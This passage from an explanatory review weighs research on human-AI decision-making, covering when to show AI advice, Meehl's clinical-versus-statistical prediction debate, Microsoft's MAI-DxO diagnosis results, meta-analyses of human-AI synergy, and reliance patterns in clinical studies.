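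With the timers, people who saw the AI's advice first took 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 55 seconds for those who answered first. Their accuracy was similar, at 74 and 76 per cent. But people who saw the advice first over-relied on it more. When the AI's answer was wrong or second-best, they gave that answer 59 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who answered first. Without the timers, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. An emergency ward might therefore prefer to show advice first, but a loan officer who is not short of time would have little reason to prefer it.

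The best time to show AI advice may also depend on the person. Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half, so a system could learn to recognise them. Swaroop and colleagues compared the two timings among participants who had received a random mix of arrangements. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who tended to over-rely scored 55 per cent when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The rest were about equally accurate either way, and faster with advice first. These results suggest that a system could make some people wait for advice and give it to others immediately, but the researchers did not build or test one.

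### Learning which help to give

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had an algorithm learn what kind of help to offer. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. The system could show an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a button that revealed the recommendation, or no help at all.

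The researchers first gave 142 people a varying mix of these. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that finds which actions lead to the best results, to choose the help for each of 64 situations. A situation combined the type of question, the person's knowledge, their "need for cognition" (how much they enjoy effortful thinking) and whether the AI's recommendation was right. The algorithm tried to maximise a reward:

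r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here *p* records whether the person answered the current question correctly, and *d* records whether they later answered a test question correctly without help. The algorithm learns a policy that maximises immediate accuracy when λ is 0, and one meant to teach when λ is 1.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy outperformed a fixed display of recommendation and explanation. It also produced synergy, but only among people with a high need for cognition in the first experiment and only among those with a low need for cognition in the second. In the first, the high-need group scored 75 per cent with the policy, against 71 per cent for the AI alone and 59 per cent for people alone. In the second, the low-need group scored 77 per cent, against 73 per cent for the AI.

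These results depend on giving the policy information about when the AI was wrong, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The policy raised accuracy largely by hiding bad recommendations. With only two plans to choose from, a system with that information could recommend the other plan whenever its first choice was wrong, and so be right every time. A real system would have only an uncertain estimate of its own reliability, so the experiments can't show whether it would achieve synergy.

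The gain in accuracy did not come mainly from adapting to personality either. The accuracy policies did not differ significantly between people with a high and a low need for cognition, meaning how much they like effortful thinking. The teaching policies did, but the one for people with a low need for cognition taught them more than the accuracy policy did in only one of the two experiments. But when advice was available on request, people with a low need for cognition clicked to see it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others. A tool that gives advice only on request may therefore be of little help to people who dislike effortful thinking.

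### Calibrating people's confidence

People who know when they are likely to be wrong can make better use of any adviser. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve this self-knowledge in *Are You Really Sure?*, and measured the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. For example, someone who feels 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers but gets seven right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. In their first study, 94 people predicted whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Those with poorly calibrated confidence showed more over-reliance and more under-reliance on the AI.

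A second study, with 241 people and no AI, compared three ways to improve calibration. Asking people why they might be wrong improved it, but they found this mentally demanding. Having people bet on their answers did not significantly improve it. The third method was feedback. People worked through 20 practice cases and, after each one, saw the right answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. This improved their calibration without making the task less pleasant.

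Ma and colleagues then tested this feedback with 117 people who made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and made a final decision. Feedback reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. People who received feedback ended up more accurate than the AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Samu and colleagues present this as an improvement on both people alone and AI alone. However, these people were already right 78 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion, and their gain after seeing it was not statistically significant, so the study provides no clear evidence of synergy. Much of the benefit may have come from practice on 20 cases with answers, which the comparison group did not have.

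Feedback also made people more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. As a result, they made more errors than the comparison group when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. The only personalised part of the method was showing people their own record. Ma and colleagues suggest matching the remedy to the person, for instance by asking overconfident people to consider why they might be wrong. The section on finance covers other researchers' attempts to shape confidence in investment decisions. A bank would be able to give its loan officers feedback on their own record only for loans it had approved.

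## The case for letting the AI decide alone

A person who makes the final decision can correct a bad AI recommendation but can also override a good one. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did not outscore the AI working alone. Supporters of automation conclude that the AI should decide alone once it is reliably better than the person.

### Clinicians against formulas

This argument is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas better predict what people will do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out Meehl's conditions for a fair comparison. The question, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, must have a short list of possible answers. The expert and the formula must also have the same information. The expert weighs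 it informally, while the formula follows fixed steps based on how often each outcome occurred in the past.

In the earliest study Meehl found, from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age, offence and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable fact. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did.

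Burgess also compared his method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. According to Recht, when the psychiatrists expected a man to break parole, one was right 30 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent. When they expected him to keep it, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for Burgess's method were 51 and 86 per cent, and it made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

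Later research has mostly found the same. Recht reports two syntheses of such comparisons, by Grove and colleagues in 2000 and by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006. Across the 136 predictions in the first, formulas were clearly better than experts in 46 per cent, roughly level in 48 per cent and clearly worse in fewer than 6 per cent. Of the 48 predictions in the second, 52 per cent favoured statistical methods, 38 per cent showed similar performance and 10 per cent favoured experts. Formulas were therefore rarely worse than experts, but often only about as good. Where the two are level, a formula may still be cheaper, but a bank that kept its officers for other reasons would give up little accuracy.

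Recht argues that the way researchers keep score almost guarantees this result. Suppose 100 past applicants had files that match the baker's in everything the model records, and 30 of them defaulted. Someone who predicts that all 100 will repay is right 70 times. An officer who sees only the same files might predict 30 defaults, but has no way to tell which 30. The officer can expect to be right about 58 times, on 49 of the applicants who repaid and 9 of those who defaulted. If a share *q* of the group defaults and the officer predicts default for a share *d*, expected accuracy is:

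*dq* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)

When *q* is below one half, this is highest at *d* = 0. A formula that always predicts the more common outcome in each group can't do worse than an expert on average, as long as it has enough past cases and the future resembles the past. This doesn't make Meehl wrong, since a lender has good reason to care about averages, but it does mean that an expert can beat the formula only by knowing something that isn't in the file.

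### The broken leg

Meehl gave a famous example of such knowledge. A formula gives Professor Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance close to zero, and the formula will be wrong because it doesn't take injuries into account. The baker's hospital contract is a similar piece of information in the bank example.

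Meehl accepted that clinicians could notice such things, but he wanted their exceptions counted like any other prediction. Once a clinician has made a definite guess, he wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially". In a 1989 article, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula do so too often, and spoil more correct predictions than they fix. They accepted that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding formulas more sparingly.

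A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula, because anybody can verify it and it makes it almost certain that the professor won't go out. The hospital contract is also easy to verify, but it is much weaker evidence, because businesses with good contracts also default. An impression that the baker is determined is weaker still. An officer who gives either of these as much weight as a broken leg will override the model far too often.

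### Microsoft's study of AI diagnosis

Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers, and thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones. Diagnosis is often open-ended, because a physician must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Some researchers now want AI to do all of this. *DxDirector* presents a language model meant to drive the whole process from a patient's first vague complaint, and describes the use of such models only as physicians' tools as a limitation.

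The most prominent evidence comes from MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft tested in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the design. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI could then ask questions and order tests before giving a single diagnosis.

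A separate language model held the full case file and revealed only what the participant asked for. If a participant ordered a test that the original physicians had not run, the model generated a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have suggested that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's answers and flagged eight as potentially problematic. Another language model graded the diagnoses on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 meant that treatment would be largely unchanged, and counted as correct. Physicians checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, mostly because the grader had been too strict.

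MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to poor-value tests and one checks for consistency. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83 per cent on the very hard cases, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On a set of more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

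The 2025 version gives the most detail on costs. The researchers priced each visit at $300 and took test prices from a large US health system. Its scores are older than those in *Science*, and the physicians worked without reference materials.

| Who made the diagnosis (2025 version) | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 79% | $7,850 |
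| MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 86% | $7,184 |

The system therefore didn't need to order more expensive tests than the physicians to outperform them. In the *Science* version, a money-saving setting was right in 81 per cent of the very hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

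Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that the 2025 comparison used extreme cases and generalists who could not search the internet or consult colleagues, and note that the company tested its own product. The newer results partly address these objections. Reference materials raised the physicians' score from 22 to 36 per cent, still far behind the AI, and the emergency cases were less extreme. But the physicians still worked alone, whereas a generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the right comparison is a whole hospital team.

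The 2025 version had no arm in which a physician worked with MAI-DxO, and the comparisons published in *Science* also tested the system and physicians separately. The results show a large advantage for AI over a lone generalist, but not whether a physician who used the system would raise or lower its 83 per cent. Microsoft plans a hospital study with real patients in Boston, in which researchers will again compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

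One of the simulated cases weakens the broken-leg defence of human judgement. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The o3 model alone pursued a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered expensive scans and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, confirmed it with a test and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Meehl's formulas could use only the facts they were given, but a system that asks questions can sometimes find the unusual fact that changes the answer.

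### From a better average to no person at all

Even a large advantage on average doesn't show that a person adds only error. Suppose the person can override the AI. Let *c* be the share of all cases in which they replace a wrong answer with a right one, and *s* the share in which they replace a right answer with a wrong one. With A for the AI's accuracy alone, joint accuracy is:

T = A + *c* − *s*

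This equation does not include the person's accuracy when working alone. If MAI-DxO gets 83 of 100 cases right, a physician who corrects six of its mistakes and changes four of its right answers to wrong ones brings the total to 85, even if that physician would have solved only 36 alone. The argument for removing the person therefore also depends on the premise that people can't pick out the AI's mistakes well enough for *c* to exceed *s*.

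*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) also shows, more formally, that synergy depends on whether the person or the AI can identify and correct the other's errors. In its framework, a broken-leg case is one where the person is right and the AI is wrong. The person can improve on the AI only if such cases exist, and must override the AI in them without overriding too many of its correct answers.

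That gets harder as the AI improves. On a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the person helps if more than half of their overrides are justified. Suppose they override a share *t* of the AI's wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. They improve the result only if:

*t*/*f* > A/(1 − A)

If the AI is right 83 per cent of the time, the person must override its wrong answers at about five times the rate of its right ones to avoid lowering accuracy. That ratio rises to 19 when the AI is 95 per cent accurate and to 99 when it is 99 per cent accurate. The task is harder with more than two possible answers, because the person may spot a mistake and replace it with another.

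People who use an AI to make decisions often do worse than the AI would alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a study in which radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from scans with about 60 per cent accuracy and an AI with 80 per cent. Radiologists who used the AI did worse than the AI alone. The article attributes this partly to people's need to feel useful, since approving every recommendation seems wrong to someone who is responsible for the outcome. People also underestimate how accurate the systems are. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone likewise found that when the AI outperformed people, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the AI alone.

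A strong AI may also discourage people from correcting it. Drawing on seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". A physician in this position adds few errors but also catches few, so the hospital gets little benefit from paying for the review.

However, the premise describes people working in one arrangement, and it can fail in another. The maze experiments in Fok and Weld's comparison showed that people can catch an AI's mistakes when its explanation lets them check the answer. In-Mind's article rejects full automation partly because removing people would hold performance at the AI's level and give up any chance of synergy. The chance of synergy is a good reason to design better arrangements, but a weak reason to keep one that does worse than the AI alone. A hospital could also keep people only for difficult cases.

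### What test scores leave out

Some objections to automation would hold even if people could never spot the AI's mistakes. One is that test cases omit much of what a clinician learns at the bedside. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of emergency-room cases, against 55 per cent for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). The model worked only from text. The researchers cautioned that clinicians must also attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

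The physicians in Microsoft's simulations had a similar handicap, because they typed questions into a chat window and never saw a patient. Meehl's rule that both sides get the same information fairly tests how well they combine it, but it excludes anything else the person would have noticed. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* raises the broader possibility that such experiments don't reproduce the natural conditions in which people judge well. How strong this objection is depends on what information a system can take in. Recht points out that computers can now process far more kinds of record than in 1954, although someone still has to notice that a patient looks frightened and write it down.

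Average accuracy can also hide rare but severe errors. Suppose the bank's model makes five mistakes in every 100 loans and an officer makes ten, all of ordinary size. If one of the model's mistakes costs as much as 20 ordinary ones, the model's losses equal 24 ordinary mistakes and the officer's equal ten. Microsoft's grading cannot reveal such a difference, because it counts both a near miss and a diagnosis that would lead to harmful care as wrong. The 304 hard cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

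M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, in which language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. Rao and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions autonomously. MAI-DxO includes a role that argues against the leading theory, which is meant to prevent the system from settling on a diagnosis too early.

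Supporters of automation can answer that physicians make severe errors too, and that the score could weight errors by severity instead of just counting them, which Recht's account of the mathematics allows. But people would first have to agree on how bad each error is, and then collect enough cases to measure errors that may occur once in thousands of decisions.

Even a more accurate system may lack the legal authority or legitimacy to decide alone. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight in high-risk uses. Recht lists the loss of discretionary judgement among the drawbacks of algorithmic decisions, and quotes a critic who calls risk scores for reoffending an opaque influence on people's fundamental rights. Burgess, however, hoped that his count would make parole decisions fairer and less political than they were when based on officials' judgement. A prisoner might reasonably want both the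 more accurate forecast and a hearing before someone open to persuasion.

Requiring a person to be involved doesn't guarantee useful judgement, since an official may approve everything or make needless changes to show that they are doing their job. As a compromise, the bank could let the model decide but give refused applicants, such as the baker, the right to ask an officer for a second look. The bank would learn whether the applicants approved by the officer repaid their loans, so it could count how often the officer's exceptions were right, as Meehl recommended.

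## Whether person and AI together beat the better of the two

Individual experiments have produced mixed results on whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments to find out whether the pair does better on average, and under what conditions.

### The average result

The review screened 5,126 papers and included 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported how well people and the AI did alone and together. Many experiments tested several arrangements or outcomes, so there were 370 effect sizes.

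The experiments measured performance in different units, such as accuracy, error or quality ratings. To make them comparable, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Here M₁ is the average score of people working with the AI, M₂ is the average score in the comparison, and SD is the standard deviation, or spread, of individual scores. J slightly shrinks results from small samples, which would otherwise be exaggerated. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means that officers with the AI score about five points higher than the comparison. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

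| Comparison | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: together against people alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy: together against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where people were stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
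| Synergy where the AI was stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score 6.4 points above people alone, but 2.3 points below the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 6.4-point gain may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias towards studies in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

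Lending and diagnosis usually count as decision tasks, in which people choose between set options or give a number. The estimated benefit of combining person and AI is significantly higher for creation tasks, such as writing a text, although it is not clearly above zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks do better because they combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in.

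Although the average effect was negative, 140 of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy in decision tasks (44 per cent) were positive. Some of those will be due to chance. Results were similar whether or not the AI showed its confidence, and the synergy estimate was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Designers often rely on these two features, but neither explained why some effects were positive and others negative.

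### Why it matters who is stronger

The best predictor of synergy was whether the person or the AI did better alone. In both the bird and hotel-review tasks, for example, the AI alone got 73 of every 100 cases right. With the bird images, people raised the total to 90, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. With the hotel reviews, the total fell to 69, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected.

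Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Thomas Malone, a co-author, gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure how well people judge when to trust the AI.

There is also a simpler explanation. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. If people mostly keep their own answers but occasionally accept a good suggestion, they will score a little above their unaided level. That counts as synergy if they were already better than the AI, but as a loss if the AI was far better, because their score then falls between their unaided level and the AI's.

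Because most of the experiments had people make the final decision after seeing an AI's complete answer, the average is weak evidence about other ways to divide the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI helps only if each gets the part they do better. In one study, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback on particular features, and the AI then made the assessment. This was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for therapists alone and 87 per cent for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote themselves.

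### Do the results hold for newer AI?

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis predate today's language models. In its data, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues called this a possible sign of progress, though the 2023 estimate was not clearly different from zero.

The newer evidence doesn't show that rise continuing. In *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and almost entirely different studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight largest outliers, so the existence of a loss is more certain than its size.

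AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions to include a paper. It found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers. The researchers' own checks were also small, and they regard these as a sanity check rather than proof that the process is reliable.

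The broad pattern therefore holds with generative AI. It helps people, but the pair still tends to do worse than the better of the two. The finding that synergy appears where people are stronger is less certain. In the new data, people with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger. In the latter case, people alone are the baseline for both augmentation and synergy, so the clear gains in the older studies may be smaller or absent with generative AI.

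Two other findings changed: explanations were now associated with larger augmentation, and dividing the work with more augmentation and more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both as ideas to test in future experiments, since studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that are no longer the strongest. As models improve, the AI will be stronger than the person in more tasks, and the older studies found losses in such tasks.

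A person and a language model together can still outperform the better of the two. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment on ordering stock in which both people and a language model could use a conventional optimisation algorithm. Averaged over three ordering problems, people who also had the language model's help scored 0.534, about 10 per cent higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of people and the model working separately.

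### Whether people had a chance to learn

The poor average may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026, first released December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Participants therefore had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

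Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, meaning that participants saw the correct answer after each case. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but both estimates were compatible with zero. The contrast was sharper among studies in which the AI explained its answers:

| AI explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
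| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This suggests that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether they were right to believe them. It would also extend Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability, because someone who can't check an explanation immediately may still learn over time which explanations go with wrong answers.

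The evidence is thin, though. None of the studies compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with data on every case. Participants learned to side with a better AI, but only when the task gave them useful signals about when the AI was right.

Feedback works best when it is quick and accurate, but it rarely is for the decisions where mistakes are most serious. Loan officers, for example, get feedback late or not at all. A bank could partly solve this by training officers on old loans whose outcomes it knows.

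### The patterns that produce synergy

To see why some pairs succeed, it helps to follow individual decisions. Campagner and colleagues describe each one with three digits, for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. A 1 means right and a 0 means wrong. There are eight such *reliance patterns*, but four of them do most of the work:

| Pattern | Who was right at first | Final decision | What happened |
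|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | Only the AI | Right | The person accepted good advice |
| 010 | Only the AI | Wrong | The person rejected good advice (under-reliance) |
| 101 | Only the person | Right | The person rejected bad advice |
| 100 | Only the person | Wrong | The person accepted bad advice (over-reliance) |

On a yes-or-no question, the person and the AI give the same answer in the other four patterns, because both are right or both are wrong. If the final decision never departs from an answer they share, synergy occurs exactly when two conditions hold. *Human Correction* means 101 is more common than 010, which makes the pair better than the AI alone. *Algorithmic Correction* means 011 is more common than 100, which makes the pair better than the person alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, since a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

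An example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that in 100 cases an AI is right in 80 and a person in 70, and that their errors are independent. Both are then right in 56 cases, only the AI in 24, only the person in 14 and neither in 6. The person sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. If they accept a share *p* of the AI's lone successes and keep a share *q* of their own, the number of right decisions is:

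T = 56 + 24*p* + 14*q*

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.5, the total is 81, one more than the AI alone. With both at 0.6, it is 78.8, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. A person at 0.6 can tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they side with whoever is right in 60 per cent of the 38 cases where the two disagree. But always siding with the AI would be right in 24 of the 38, or 63 per cent. Perfect judgement would bring the total to 94.

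Human Correction gives the same threshold. The 101 cases number 14*q* and the 010 cases number 24(1 − *p*), so the pair beats the AI only if:

14*q* > 24(1 − *p*)

Now suppose the AI is right in 95 cases and the person still in 70. On average, only the AI is right in 28.5 cases and only the person in 3.5. The person can therefore add at most 3.5 correct answers to the AI's 95, but could wrongly overrule the AI in as many as 28.5 cases. Even if they keep all 3.5 (*q* = 1), *p* must exceed about 0.88 for the pair to beat the AI. If they keep half, *p* must exceed about 0.94.

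With the stronger AI, the behaviour that gained one case with the weaker AI (*p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.5) gives a total of 89.6. That is more than five below the stronger AI alone, but well above the 81 that the same person reached with the weaker AI. A hospital that can't remove the physician should therefore still prefer the stronger system, even though the physician and AI together beat the better of the two only with the weaker one.

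### How much the errors overlap

The example assumes that the person and the AI make independent errors, which favours the combination. Suppose instead that they tend to find the same cases hard, so that both are right in 64 cases, only the AI in 16, only the person in 6 and neither in 14. Their accuracies are still 70 and 80 per cent, but with *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.5 they now get 79 cases right together, one fewer than the AI alone, where the earlier example showed a small gain.

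Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that combine a person's answer with an AI's according to how confident each is. They prove that no such rule can beat the better of the two once the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's reaches a certain threshold. The threshold falls as the number of possible answers rises, and with five it is roughly half what it is with two. The proof doesn't cover discussion in which the person and the AI arrive at an answer that neither had at first.

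Confidence can also be a poor guide when it is accurate on average. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and an AI who are each right about how often things happen, so that events they call 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. Any fixed rule for turning their two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it practically always follows the same one. The rule also has to suit the way the two sets of errors are related. Peng and colleagues identify one safe arrangement, in which one side steps in only to fix the other's obvious errors, as in Meehl's broken-leg case.

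These limits apply to rules and habits that don't fit the situation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the truth, their own judgement and the AI's output are related. Such a person can't lose from seeing the advice, because they would ignore it when it was worthless. They gain less when the AI draws on information they already have or when they are already expert. If real people do worse with advice, the cause must be how they use it. But a loan officer could learn how these things are related only from a long record of outcomes, which most of the experiments didn't provide.

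### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven sets of clinical decisions. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis or rating, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table give *p* and *q*, calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Accepted the AI when only it was right (*p*) | Kept own answer when only they were right (*q*) |
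|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

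Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in the last three studies, the only three in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues attribute these failures to the dominance trap, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

The counts suggest that the main problem was instead that clinicians relied too little on the AI. In the four failures, when only the clinician was right, they kept their answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time, so they seldom gave up a correct diagnosis because of the AI. But when only the AI was right, they rejected its advice in 59 to 84 per cent of cases. The AI's lead was also not always large. For small-bowel lesions it was three points, and the pair made only 21 fewer correct decisions than the AI out of 4,480.

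In all seven studies, clinicians answered first, which may have encouraged them to defend their answers. The studies are poor evidence for a dominance trap, but one could still arise where the AI's answer comes first or where people have worked with a strong system for months.

The ulcerative colitis and small-bowel results also support the simpler explanation of why it matters which side is stronger. Both come from the same project, and in both tasks clinicians accepted the AI's answer in about a third of the cases where only the AI was right. If anything, they were worse at keeping their own correct answers in the colitis task. Yet only the colitis task produced synergy, because the AI was weaker than the clinicians there. A hospital that saw a similar gain might wrongly conclude that its staff knew when to trust the system.

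The colorectal and X-ray studies are more encouraging, because clinicians accepted most of the AI's good advice and still rejected most of its bad advice. In the X-ray study they also changed answers on which they and the AI had agreed. They reversed 10 of 14 shared errors, but spoiled 16 of 177 shared right answers. For such cases Campagner and colleagues give a more general condition, in which the corrections must outweigh any net loss from abandoning shared answers:

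T − A = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

Here each pattern stands for its number of cases, and T and A are the numbers of right decisions by the pair and by the AI alone. For the X-rays, the pair made (45 − 9) + (10 − 16) = 30 more right decisions than the AI alone, out of 288. As in the trial by Everett and colleagues, some of the gain may come from taking a second look.

### How much possible synergy goes unrealised

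*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the difference between what people and AI achieve together and what they could achieve. Researchers measured it in two experiments from 2026. In both, they asked online participants and an AI the same questions separately, then calculated the score of a perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either side has it. The available synergy is this score minus the score of the better side.

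*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared human participants with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the participants' majority answer 49.9 per cent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 77.8 per cent. The best practical method, which chose between the two according to their confidence, reached 69.3 per cent. That was less than 5 per cent of the possible gain over GPT-5-mini alone, and the study was too small to distinguish it from zero.

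The AI was the only one right on about 28 per cent of these questions, and people were the only ones right on about 9 per cent. To beat the AI, a selector would therefore have to pick the right side in 76 per cent of the cases where only one was right. The AI's confidence was a poor basis for choosing, because it was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the deception questions, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

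Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found better conditions for combining human and AI judgements. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer was taken as the human answer. The human answer was right on 62.5 per cent of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. Choosing the right answer whenever either had given it would have raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent.

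Because the two sides were evenly matched, a selector needed to pick the right one in only 55 per cent of the cases where one was right and the other wrong, but the tested methods did not do so reliably. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they chose the best selection method for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below that of the better side alone.

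Perfect selection overstates what can be gained by choosing between a person's answer and an AI's. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right on half of the AI's errors, and no method could reliably tell those lucky guesses from knowledge, so part of the available synergy could never have been achieved. However, people who discuss a case with an AI may find a better answer than either had alone, which selection can't do.

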